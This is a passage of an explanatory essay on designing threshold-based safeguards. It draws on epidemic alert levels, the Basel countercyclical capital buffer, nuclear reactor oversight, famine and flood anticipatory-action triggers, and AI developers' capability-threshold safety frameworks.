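| 3.5 days | 0 | – |

This calculation assumes that the mild levels don't slow growth at all. If they do, more thresholds fit. A city can also have more levels if it is willing to move up before it knows whether the last step worked. But when a risk grows quickly, one large step is better than a long series of small ones, which mostly delays the measures that matter.

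Extra levels also make a scheme harder to follow, because people have to know which level applies and what it requires of them. Two levels with nearly the same measures add a threshold without adding protection. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* presents much simpler rules, which predict only whether Covid-19 patients are likely to exceed a chosen share of hospital capacity within four or eight weeks. The rules were meant to be easy to communicate.

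### Three ways to prevent flicker

An indicator close to its threshold will cross it repeatedly by chance, and safeguards that change every week are expensive and confusing. Designers have three remedies:

- *Hysteresis:* the organisation tightens at one value and relaxes only at a lower one.
- *Minimum stay:* once the organisation has tightened, it keeps the stricter level for a set time, whatever the indicator does.
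- *Run of readings:* the organisation changes level only after several consecutive readings on the other side of the threshold.

The next table applies them to an invented county that tightens at ten weekly admissions per 100,000 residents. Under hysteresis, it relaxes when admissions fall below seven. The minimum stay is three weeks, and the required run is two readings.

| Week | Admissions | One threshold | Hysteresis | Minimum stay | Run of readings |
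|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 11 | strict | strict | strict | – |
| 3 | 9 | – | strict | strict | – |
| 4 | 12 | strict | strict | strict | – |
| 5 | 8 | – | strict | – | – |
| 6 | 13 | strict | strict | strict | – |
| 7 | 11 | strict | strict | strict | strict |
| 8 | 9 | – | strict | strict | strict |
| 9 | 10 | strict | strict | strict | strict |
| 10 | 8 | – | strict | – | strict |
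| 11 | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| 12 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| **Changes of level** | | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Strict weeks** | | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

With one threshold, the county changes level eight times in 12 weeks. Hysteresis reduces this to two changes and doesn't delay the first tightening, but the county spends four more weeks under strict rules. Requiring a run of readings also results in two changes, but the county tightens five weeks later, which could be disastrous in a fast epidemic. If the county required the run only before relaxing the rules, the result in this example would be the same as with hysteresis.

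The minimum stay still allows four changes, but businesses know the shortest time a closure will last. The minimum should apply only to the stricter level. Austin's simulated two-week minimum applied to every stage, so if admissions were doubling weekly, they would quadruple while the city waited to tighten.

With hysteresis, the gap between the thresholds for stepping up and stepping down has to be wider than the indicator's random variation. If a county of 100,000 people has a true average of ten admissions a week, it will record fewer than seven in about 13% of weeks by chance. A county of a million with the same rate will fall below seven per 100,000 in fewer than one week in a thousand. Small places therefore need a wider gap or a longer averaging period.

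The gap also has to allow for renewed growth, because the safeguards themselves are part of the reason the indicator fell. If admissions start to double every T days once the county relaxes, they climb from the relaxing threshold φ back to the tightening threshold θ in

T · log₂(θ/φ) days

Admissions take about half a doubling time to rise from seven to ten, or less than four days if they double weekly. To stay open for four weeks at that speed, the county would have to wait until admissions had fallen to about 0.6 per 100,000. If they double every 28 days, relaxing at five is enough. But waiting for a lower level keeps the strict rules in place longer. If admissions halve every three weeks under those rules, they take three weeks to fall from ten to five and 12 weeks to fall from ten to 0.6. An intermediate level lets the county lift some measures early and find out whether growth resumes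 before it lifts the rest.

### How often American counties changed level

The CDC's Community Levels used the same thresholds for moving up and moving down. Mokhtar and colleagues applied the agency's definitions to county data from the end of July 2020 to the end of July 2022, most of it from before the scheme began. About 25% of counties changed level from one week to the next, and 40% changed at least once within three weeks.

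The medium level was the least stable. Only 30% of counties at that level stayed there throughout the next two weeks, compared with 63% at the low level and 57% at the high level. A county can leave the medium level in either direction, and the band was narrow, running from 10% to just under 15% of hospital beds when there were few new cases.

Mokhtar and colleagues widened the medium level rather than trying hysteresis. When they lowered the bed threshold from 10% to 5%, the share of medium counties that kept their level for three weeks rose from 30% to 45%. When they also lowered the admissions threshold from ten to five per 100,000, the share rose to 53%. But the lower thresholds would put more counties at the medium level, some of them with little risk.

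The researchers conclude that such changes may reduce variability without weakening the levels as predictors of high mortality. The evidence on prediction is weaker than the evidence on variability, because it comes from an earlier study of the version with the lower bed threshold and the researchers did not test prediction themselves. They expect little loss because the high level stays much the same. That is plausible, but they also call for a test on new data.

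Missing data caused part of the flicker. To protect privacy, the published figures hide any hospital's count of fewer than four occupied beds, which affected about 40% of the bed data. When the researchers excluded those entries, stability rose to 84% at the low level and 82% at the high level, but only to 35% at the medium level. Rural and less populous counties changed level most often, as expected from the random variation in small numbers. The researchers suggest these counties may need different thresholds.

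### A buffer for banks without steps

A scheme can avoid switching back and forth between levels by having no separate levels, and bank regulators have designed one that way. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added a countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build it up while credit is growing too fast, and regulators release it in a crisis so that banks can take losses and keep lending. When the buffer is at its usual maximum of 2.5%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold an extra £2.5 billion of capital.

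The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a formula for the buffer, which has three steps:

1. Divide all credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP.
2. Subtract the ratio's long-term trend, which a statistical filter estimates from past data, with more weight on recent quarters. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.
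3. Convert the gap into a buffer. It is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% from a gap of 10 points. In between,

buffer = 2.5% · (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. If the gap drifts between 5.9 and 6.1, the buffer moves by only 0.06 percentage points, so small fluctuations do little harm. Banks can comply with a requirement of 1.31%, but few public safeguards can be adjusted so finely; a school, for example, is either open or closed.

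The Basel Committee chose the two thresholds by working back from past crises. Banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital, so the lower threshold had to be low enough to be crossed two to three years before a crisis, but high enough not to be crossed in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP gap (points) | Buffer under the formula |
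|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005, fourth | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 2006, second | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2006, third | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third (crisis begins) | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The first signal would have come three years before the crisis, and the signal for the full buffer one year before. With a full year's notice, banks would have completed the buffer just as the crisis began. In practice, the signals and the completed buffer would have come slightly later, because statisticians publish each quarter's figures only after the quarter ends.

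### Slow to build, fast to release

In the same data, the formula is a poor guide to when to release the buffer. The British gap kept widening for a year and a half after the crisis began, partly because GDP was falling. In the second quarter of 2009 it was still 21 points, so the formula would have required the full buffer while banks needed that capital to absorb losses. In Japan the gap narrowed too early. It averaged about 12 points in the third, fourth and fifth years before the crisis of 1992 but only 2.5 points in the last year, so the formula would have removed nearly the whole buffer before banks needed it.

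A slow indicator suits the build-up because excess credit accumulates over years and banks need months to raise capital. The gap moves smoothly, so regulators who follow it rarely have to reverse a decision they made last quarter. Once a crisis starts, a delay of even a few months can force banks to cut lending, so the Basel Committee lets reductions in the capital requirement take effect immediately and advises regulators to use market indicators as well. One is the credit spread, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers, which rises quickly when investors get worried.

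Credit spreads would be a bad guide to building the buffer. American data suggest that regulators using them would have judged the period around the 2001 recession more serious than the banking troubles of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Committee warns against relying on spreads alone even for release, since they can rise for unrelated reasons. House and share prices start falling back towards their trend long before banks get into trouble, so regulators who followed them would release the buffer too early.

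In a crisis, regulators need to release a capital buffer quickly so that banks can use it, whereas in an epidemic officials need to tighten restrictions quickly because the restrictions protect people while they are in force. The Basel Committee also recommends that authorities announce how long they expect a release to last. This works like a minimum stay at the lower level, since banks that expect the requirement to return soon would hoard the capital instead of lending.

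### Criticism of the gap

Regulators have to estimate the trend from past data alone, and statisticians later revise the figures for credit and GDP. A long boom raises the trend, so the gap understates the boom. In Britain the trend rose from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to 136% when the crisis began. After a bust, the trend can stay high for years, so the gap may be far below zero when the next boom starts. The Basel Committee concedes that the trend "does not capture turning points well" and tells authorities to treat the formula as a starting point for judgement.

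The gap also misses crises that banks import from abroad. Germany's gap averaged 11 points below zero in the year before its banks ran into trouble in 2007, so the formula would have required no buffer on their German loans. The rules partly correct for this by setting each bank's buffer as the average of the buffers in all the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms, including the problems of measurement, but defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, argues from European data that the gap is not always the best indicator for covering banks' loan losses. Both can be right, because an indicator may predict a crisis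 without predicting how much banks will lose. In the European Union, policymakers combine the formula with other evidence, an approach the European Central Bank (2019) calls "guided discretion".

The formula also sets the buffer at zero in normal times, so regulators have nothing to release if a shock comes without a credit boom. They can solve this with a positive neutral buffer, which is above zero even when credit is growing normally. Banks then bear the cost of extra capital in quiet years, but the protection no longer depends on a warning. The buffer may also make banks more willing to use their capital in a crisis. They could legally draw on some of their other buffers, but may hesitate to fall below a regulatory threshold unless the authorities lower it.

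The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), part of the consolidated guidelines it published on 1 January 2026, permits but does not require a positive neutral buffer. It refers to a November 2024 review of different countries' practices. The Committee still expects authorities to calculate and publish the gap, and warns, as before, that the gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times".

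### The nuclear action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses levels to decide how closely to inspect each power reactor. Since April 2000, owners have reported performance indicators, such as unplanned changes in power and leaks of reactor coolant, and NRC inspectors have added their own findings. The agency rates each result green for acceptable performance, or white, yellow or red for increasing safety significance.

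An action matrix turns the colours into one of five levels. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed the oversight process's first decade in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011).

| Level | Reactor's performance | NRC's response | Average number of reactors, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee Response | As expected | Normal inspections | 80 |
| Regulatory Response | Slightly worse in one area | More inspections | 17 |
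| Degraded Cornerstone | Worse still, or worse in a second area | Additional inspections | 4 |
| Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Deeper or broader decline | Further action | 2 |
| Unacceptable Performance | Extreme problems | Shutdown | 0 |

The matrix considers both the number of problems and their severity, so two white findings lead to a different response than a single yellow one. A reactor with a poor inspection finding can step down only after the NRC inspects it again and confirms that the owner has fixed the problem. This prevents moving back and forth between levels better than waiting for a good number, which might be luck, but the reactor can't step down until inspectors are available.

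The middle levels are useful because a false alarm wastes little more than some inspectors' time, while a true one produces better information. UCS considers the case of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona the system at its best. The owner dismissed the first poor results as isolated events and statistical anomalies, but the extra inspections found more problems. The reactors moved up two more levels, and the owner replaced the senior managers.

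Its overall verdict is harsher, because 20 reactors spent at least 40% of the decade above the lowest level. That figure is ambiguous, since a system that detects problems well would also keep troubled reactors at higher levels. A clearer weakness is that the owners' indicators were green more than 99% of the time, according to a 2006 government investigation that UCS cites. Almost every move between levels therefore depended on inspectors' findings, and inspectors find fewer problems where they inspect less.

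### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lid might have lasted another two to 13 months.

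The plant had been at the lowest level of the action matrix. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, confirms that the owner, FirstEnergy, had received only green ratings since the system began. The corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years, so the ratings did not originally cause the failure, but they did nothing to correct it.

One reason was the threshold for leaks. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of coolant leakage from unknown sources, a limit dating from 1973 and based on the measuring technology of the time. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak behind the hole at 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Lowering the limit that far would not have worked, because the measured rate fluctuated so much that it was sometimes negative.

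A comparison with the plant's own history would have been more informative. Unexplained leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999, it settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times as high. A CUSUM could have detected such a rise. The increase was several times larger than the estimated leak from the nozzle, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, but an alarm would still have given inspectors a reason to search.

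They had other evidence too. Workers seldom had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged within days or weeks, and in 1999 they began to collect rust. A laboratory concluded that the rust probably came from a very small steam leak. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that each symptom revealed little by itself, and that nobody at the agency had assessed them together. A matrix that combines colours can't assess such symptoms together either, because it rates several green results as green overall.

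The system also reduced the information that reached the NRC's managers. From 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage, which was below the limit, disappeared from their reports. GAO found that plants with good ratings received less attention, and that the regional office had sent its staff to plants with known problems. UCS describes the resulting loop, in which few inspections produced few findings, which made the plant look safe and justified even fewer inspections. To break such a loop, a designer can reserve some inspections for plants at the lowest level, choose their subjects partly at random, and protect them from cuts when other plants need attention.

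After FirstEnergy found the hole, the NRC suspended its normal oversight process at the plant (NRC inspection letter, 2002) instead of moving the plant up the matrix step by step. It put a special panel in charge until the restart in March 2004. The agency later changed its inspection procedures, after noting that FirstEnergy had often postponed maintenance that could have prevented the corrosion or revealed it earlier. But it disagreed with GAO's recommendation to develop more ways to identify deteriorating safety early.

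## Acting on forecasts before harm is confirmed

Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw early signs of corrosion, but no rule required them to act. Aid agencies had the same problem in Somalia in 2011. Analysts warned of a food crisis for 11 months, but most relief came only after the United Nations confirmed a famine, when more than 20,000 people a month were already dying. Some agencies now plan and fund measures in advance and start them when a forecast crosses a threshold. Forecasts are often wrong, so how early to act depends on what each measure costs.

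### A trigger that requires deaths

UN agencies, governments and charities rate hunger on a scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). An area is in one of the upper four phases when at least 20% of its households are in that phase or worse. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) gives the malnutrition and death rates for each phase.

| Phase | Children with acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
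|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Below 5% | – |
| 2 Stressed | 5 to 10% | – |
| 3 Crisis | 10 to 15% | – |
| 4 Emergency | 15 to 30% | 1 to 2 |
| 5 Famine | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The IPC (2025) defines famine by three thresholds, all of which must be crossed: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Famine therefore can't be classified until the slowest indicator, usually deaths, crosses its threshold. FEWS NET (2012) reports that in the 2011 Somali surveys, malnutrition was above its threshold in 11 of 16 locations, but the death rate was above its threshold in only five areas.

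A death rate of two per 10,000 people per day means 200 deaths a day in a population of a million. Southern Somalia's normal rate was between 0.5 and 0.8, so at the threshold 120 to 150 more people than usual would be dying every day. The current rate may be higher, because the standard survey asks households about deaths over the previous three months. If deaths double every month, a three-month average of two per 10,000 corresponds to a current rate of nearly five. Analysts then need time to review the evidence, and a separate panel, the Famine Review Committee, also reviews any potential famine.

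A strict definition makes the word "famine" credible and allows comparisons between countries. Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme, told UN News (2024) that a famine is in a way an admission of collective failure. A famine declaration is therefore a reasonable measure of failure but a poor trigger for relief. The IPC scale is also meant to prompt action in its earlier phases, but in Somalia donors mostly waited for the last, famine.

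### Somalia, 2010 to 2012

FEWS NET, the US government's famine early-warning network, issued 16 warnings starting in August 2010, according to PRI's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people* (2016). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) reports that one of them, in March 2011, specifically warned of famine. The UN declared famine in Somalia on 20 July. By then, surveyors had found 6.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day in farming communities along the river in Lower Shabelle, three times the famine threshold.

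Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, used about 200 household surveys to estimate the death toll, with a statistical model for the places and months without a survey. Their best estimate is 258,000 more deaths than normal between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. The total depends on what death rate counts as normal, and under two other assumptions it could be as low as 143,000.

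Many of these people died before the declaration. Excess deaths were above 20,000 a month from May 2011, so more than 50,000 people, a fifth of the total, died between the start of May and 20 July. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years*, a summary from Checchi's university, puts the peak at about 30,000 a month between May and August, which would raise that number to 80,000. Neither figure includes the deaths from October 2010 to April 2011, which are harder to date because few surveys covered that period and the estimates come mostly from the model.

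One input to the model could have served as a leading indicator. It is the amount of grain that a day's wage buys, which analysts can record at markets every month without waiting for anyone to die. The model relates it to deaths about two months later. For farmers and herders in the south, with some fighting nearby but no epidemic, its coefficients give these death rates:

| A day's wage buys | WFP present | Deaths per 10,000 a day |
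|---|---|---|
| 25,000 kilocalories or more | Yes | about 1.0 |
| Less than 10,000 kilocalories | Yes | about 1.3 |
| Less than 10,000 kilocalories | No | about 2.0 |

When Checchi and Robinson tested the model on surveys they had left out of the fitting, 77% of its estimates were within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 a day. That is accurate enough to distinguish a normal month from a severe famine, but not to tell which side of the threshold an area is on. They built the model after the famine, so it does not prove that anyone could have predicted the famine this well. Aid was absent where insecurity and restrictions kept agencies out, so the gap between the last two rows may partly reflect other hardships in those places.

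Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, conceded that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action" (UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013)). Earlier funding alone would not have been enough, because agencies could not reach most of the affected people. It is also unclear how many lives the eventual relief saved, because although deaths fell quickly in late 2011, epidemics were subsiding at the same time, and a bumper harvest followed in early 2012. As a cheaper improvement, Checchi and Robinson recommend holding the year's first round of surveys between February and April instead of in June and July.

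### Famine classifications from 2024 to 2026

The IPC's reliance on surveys has led to disputes in more recent wars. In August 2024 the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur, and in August 2025 the IPC classified Gaza Governorate as being in famine. Sudan's government rejected the Zamzam finding and later suspended its cooperation with the IPC. Israel rejected the Gaza classification, objecting that analysts had measured children's upper arms instead of comparing their weight with their height. The IPC's famine threshold is 15% of children acutely malnourished by the arm measurement and 30% by weight and height. The IPC answered that its rules already allowed the arm measurement. Checchi and Robinson found that both methods showed the same sharp rise in malnutrition in Somalia in 2011. This supports using arm measurements to follow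 a trend, but it does not settle which percentage should count as famine.

The agencies forecast that hunger will worsen in 16 countries and territories between December 2026 and May 2027. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026) reports that 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan in Sudan risk famine through January if fighting intensifies and access deteriorates. Malnutrition alone was already above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur (allAfrica, 2026). The agencies lowered Gaza's alert level after the October 2025 ceasefire let in more aid, but about two thirds of its people still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse.

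Yemen shows how a trigger based on surveys can fail to activate. *UN Warns Hunger Will Deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that there is no recent assessment of Houthi-controlled areas and that the Houthis are holding 73 UN staff. An authority that keeps surveyors out can prevent a classification, which has much the same effect as an override. Where surveyors cannot work, agencies must rely on evidence they can collect from outside, such as prices, rainfall or satellite images.

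### How a forecast releases money

In anticipatory action, agencies agree beforehand who will receive help, which fund will pay and what forecast will release the money. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe a UN pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which had its second-highest monsoon floods since 1989 in July 2020. The scheme had five steps:

1. *Hazard model.* Forecasters predicted the river's flow at a central gauge, using the Global Flood Awareness System and Bangladesh's own 15-day forecasts.
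2. *Readiness trigger.* This required a chance above 50%, ten days ahead, that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days in a row. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. The forecast crossed the threshold on 4 July, and WFP began phoning households on existing lists to check their details.
3. *Activation trigger.* This required a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met it on 11 July, which committed WFP to paying.
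4. *Released funds.* The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had agreed to provide the money. WFP sent 23,434 households the equivalent of $53 each by mobile phone, about $1.2 million in total. The sum covered roughly two weeks of food.
5. *Time left.* More than half of the households were sent their money on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the gauge. Many villages flooded later than that, so the average household had seven days.

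In the 2019 floods, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak. The readiness trigger was essential to the improvement. WFP made its first payments ten days after that trigger. If it had waited until 11 July to start checking households and taken just as long, the first payments would have gone out on 21 July, four days after the peak at the gauge.

### What the early cash achieved

WFP paid recipients only through bKash, a mobile-payment company, and left out households whose bKash account was missing, blocked or wrongly recorded. These excluded households formed a comparison group, although WFP had not chosen recipients at random. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 excluded ones from the same lists and areas. They did so by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the transfer, about when conventional aid would have arrived.

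| Outcome | No transfer | Transfer | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% | Yes |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% | Yes |
| Children ate three meals the day before | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Household diet score, from 0 to 112 | 39.5 | 39.8 | No |
| Paid hours of work per adult in the last week | 9.3 | 9.3 | No |

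The transfer also made no clear difference to borrowing or to money received from relatives. The largest effect comes from a second, smaller survey five months after the flood. There, 29% of the comparison households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood, compared with about 11% of the households selected for payment. That is a reduction of 62%. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, a working paper by Pople, Dercon and colleagues (2021), gave 36%. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate relies on memory and on areas that may have flooded less badly.

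By the second survey, the comparison households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction. Adults in the paid households were eating better than adults in the comparison households, but this result needs confirmation because there had been no clear difference two months earlier.

The researchers had no data on the households from before the flood, so they could not rule out earlier differences between the two groups. The paid group had slightly more schooling, but most of the welfare results were similar among people with no schooling. Disappointment among neighbours who received nothing could explain part of the difference in life satisfaction. The effects probably look too small, because about 12% of the comparison group reported receiving a WFP transfer and 8% of the selected group reported receiving none. The difference between being paid and not being paid may be about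 a quarter larger than the table shows.

The study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that cash before a flood is better than the same amount soon afterwards. Pople and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing villages that flooded at different times after the first payments. Each extra day between the first payment and the flood seemed to improve life satisfaction and children's meals slightly, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Their 2024 draft presented the benefit of acting one day earlier as a finding, but the published version calls it exploratory. The better argument for paying early is that people can move animals and buy food before a flood only if they have the money by then. Even so, they may have prepared partly because the unexpected payment served as a warning.

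There is little other evidence. Studies of the 2017 floods in Bangladesh and of a severe winter in Mongolia also suggested benefits, but Pople and colleagues consider the samples too small and the comparison groups too different. They also cite a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes, only eight of which measured the impact of aid in the emergency phase.

### When the forecast is wrong

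The Bangladesh evaluation covers a year in which the forecast was right, so it provides little evidence about the consequences of paying out when no flood comes or failing to pay when one does. Payments in 131 local areas depended on a single gauge, although the water peaked at different times across those areas, from mid-July to early August. A village could flood badly while the river at the gauge stayed below the threshold, and its households would get nothing.

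The IPC warned that displaced people around the city of Baidoa, Somalia, were at risk of famine in a plausible worst case that included extreme flooding. *Baidoa famine risk eases* (Williams, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the flooding had not happened and was unlikely before the end of the year. Any aid sent because of the warning would still have been useful, because the area remained in the Emergency phase with critical levels of malnutrition.

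A famine forecast is hard to judge once people act on it. *Famine is at the door in Somalia, UN warns* (Health Policy Watch, 2022) reported a UN projection of famine in Somalia's Bay region between October and December unless aid increased urgently. If aid then arrives and no famine follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or the aid may have worked. Flood forecasts are easier to check, because giving people cash doesn't change the height of the river. A designer can therefore keep separate records of how well the scheme predicts the hazard, such as drought or high water, and how well it predicts the harm.

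### Matching the cost to the evidence

Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 10. A measure that prevents the whole loss is worth taking when the probability of a flood is above the cost-loss ratio, which is the measure's cost divided by the loss. That threshold is 10% for a measure that costs 1 and 50% for one that costs 5. A leading indicator can therefore be enough to justify a cheap measure, while an expensive one requires stronger evidence.

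The costly measure is needed only if the cheap one doesn't prevent the whole loss. Cheap measures usually prevent less, which also raises their cutoffs. If the cheap measure prevents a loss of only 4, its cutoff is 25%. The costly measure can then prevent at most the remaining 6, so its cutoff rises to 83%.

Some cheap steps prevent no harm by themselves but make a later measure possible, as the phone calls did in Bangladesh. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of a flood in ten days. Five days later, that chance will either rise to 90%, with a probability of one third, or drop to zero. Sending cash costs 5 and prevents a loss of 10 if the flood comes, but the cash can arrive in time only if the agency has already spent 0.5 on checking its lists.

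| Strategy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% of 10 | 3.0 |
| Check the lists and pay at once | 0.5 + 5 | 5.5 |
| Check the lists now and pay only if the forecast rises | 0.5 + one third of 5 | 2.2 |

Paying at once is worse than doing nothing, but preparing and then waiting is better than either. With forecasts that improve like this, checking the lists is worthwhile once the probability of a flood exceeds about 11%, while paying is worthwhile only above 50%. A scheme therefore benefits from two triggers, with the first set at a lower probability.

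A measure can also be expensive without being wasteful. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent before a flood that never comes still goes to poor households. If 4 of the 5 spent would do as much good in a dry year, a false alarm wastes only 1. A correct alarm still gains 5, the loss of 10 minus the cost of 5. The cutoff falls from 50% to about 17%, because acting is then worthwhile whenever

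5p > 1 · (1 − p)

The same calculation applies to any step that an agency can largely undo, such as stocking food that it can later move to another district. The March 2011 warning about Somalia could have justified more surveys and cash for families already short of food, even if analysts had thought the chance of famine was below 50 percent.

### What limits the rule

A designer can compare a forecast with a cutoff only if the forecast comes with a reliable probability. Flood forecasters on the Jamuna can check their probabilities against many years of river data, and Pople and colleagues credit the forecasts' accuracy to decades of investment and favourable geography. Famines are rarer and often depend on the course of a war. The IPC's "risk of famine" describes a plausible worst case without a probability, so an agency has to estimate one itself before it can apply a cutoff of 10% or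 50%.

The cutoff is higher when funds are small. If an agency has enough money for only one payment a season, paying out on a false alarm in June leaves it with nothing for a flood in August. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a later flood, and saving the payment for that flood would gain 5. Spending the money now costs an extra 1 on average, which raises the cutoff for a payment of 5 from 50% to 60%. The problem is getting worse in the five countries of highest concern, where food and nutrition aid fell by 62% between 2022 and 2025. Fahmy puts the fall in Yemen at 79%.

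Preparations also cost money in years when nothing happens. Bangladesh already had river forecasts, lists of poor households and mobile payments that almost everyone could use. A country without these would have to build and maintain them. If a flood comes once in five years, the agency pays for five years of upkeep per flood. A payment that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 10 gains 5 per flood. Even with perfect forecasts, upkeep of 0.5 a year would use up half of that gain, and upkeep of 1 a year would use up all of it.

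## Capability thresholds for advanced AI systems

AI developers have no equivalent of the Jamuna's river records for models that help terrorists make a pathogen or that break into power grids on their own, and the first case could do too much harm for developers to wait and learn from it. They therefore tie their safeguards to a model's capabilities, which they can test before anyone misuses the model. Capability is a leading indicator because it comes before harm, but developers often measure it late. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its new model Astra might have reached the highest level on its scale of hacking ability, the model already existed, and the company was still building the safeguards for that level.

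### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which findings about a model require which safeguards. It relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The research organisation METR (2025) has written an example for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Among the frameworks in actual use, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a process with five main steps:

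1. *Choosing the harm.* OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be plausible, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy, and the ability behind it must be measurable. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
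2. *Setting the thresholds.* Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from nothing more than a general goal.
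3. *Testing.* Every model takes a set of automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower investigations. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, along with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve.
4. *Deciding.* An internal group of OpenAI leaders reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.
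5. *Applying safeguards.* A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage inside the company, or thieves could steal it.

Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and the model's help with AI research to the way OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. If the company compared each model with the previous one instead, a long series of small improvements might never cross a threshold.

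Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar structure.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.0, February 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Name of the thresholds | Capability thresholds | High and Critical capability thresholds | Critical capability levels |
| Areas covered | Include chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research |
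| How the developer justifies its safeguards | Risk Reports on abilities and safeguards | Safeguards Report to the internal advisory group | Safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

The versions differ in how firmly they tie safeguards to thresholds. In its third version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever safeguards are missing. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin, in the sense used in earlier sections, to its early-warning tests. Its alert threshold is meant to flag a model before it can reach a critical level between two rounds of testing.

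*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. The critique also objects that the threshold requires automation, although a model could make human hackers far more effective without automating their work. If so, harm could occur before the model reaches the threshold, however good the tests are. The critique calls the Critical threshold "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the 2025 version, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

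### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and regulators could also set thresholds on the risk itself, or on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so measuring it causes no delay.

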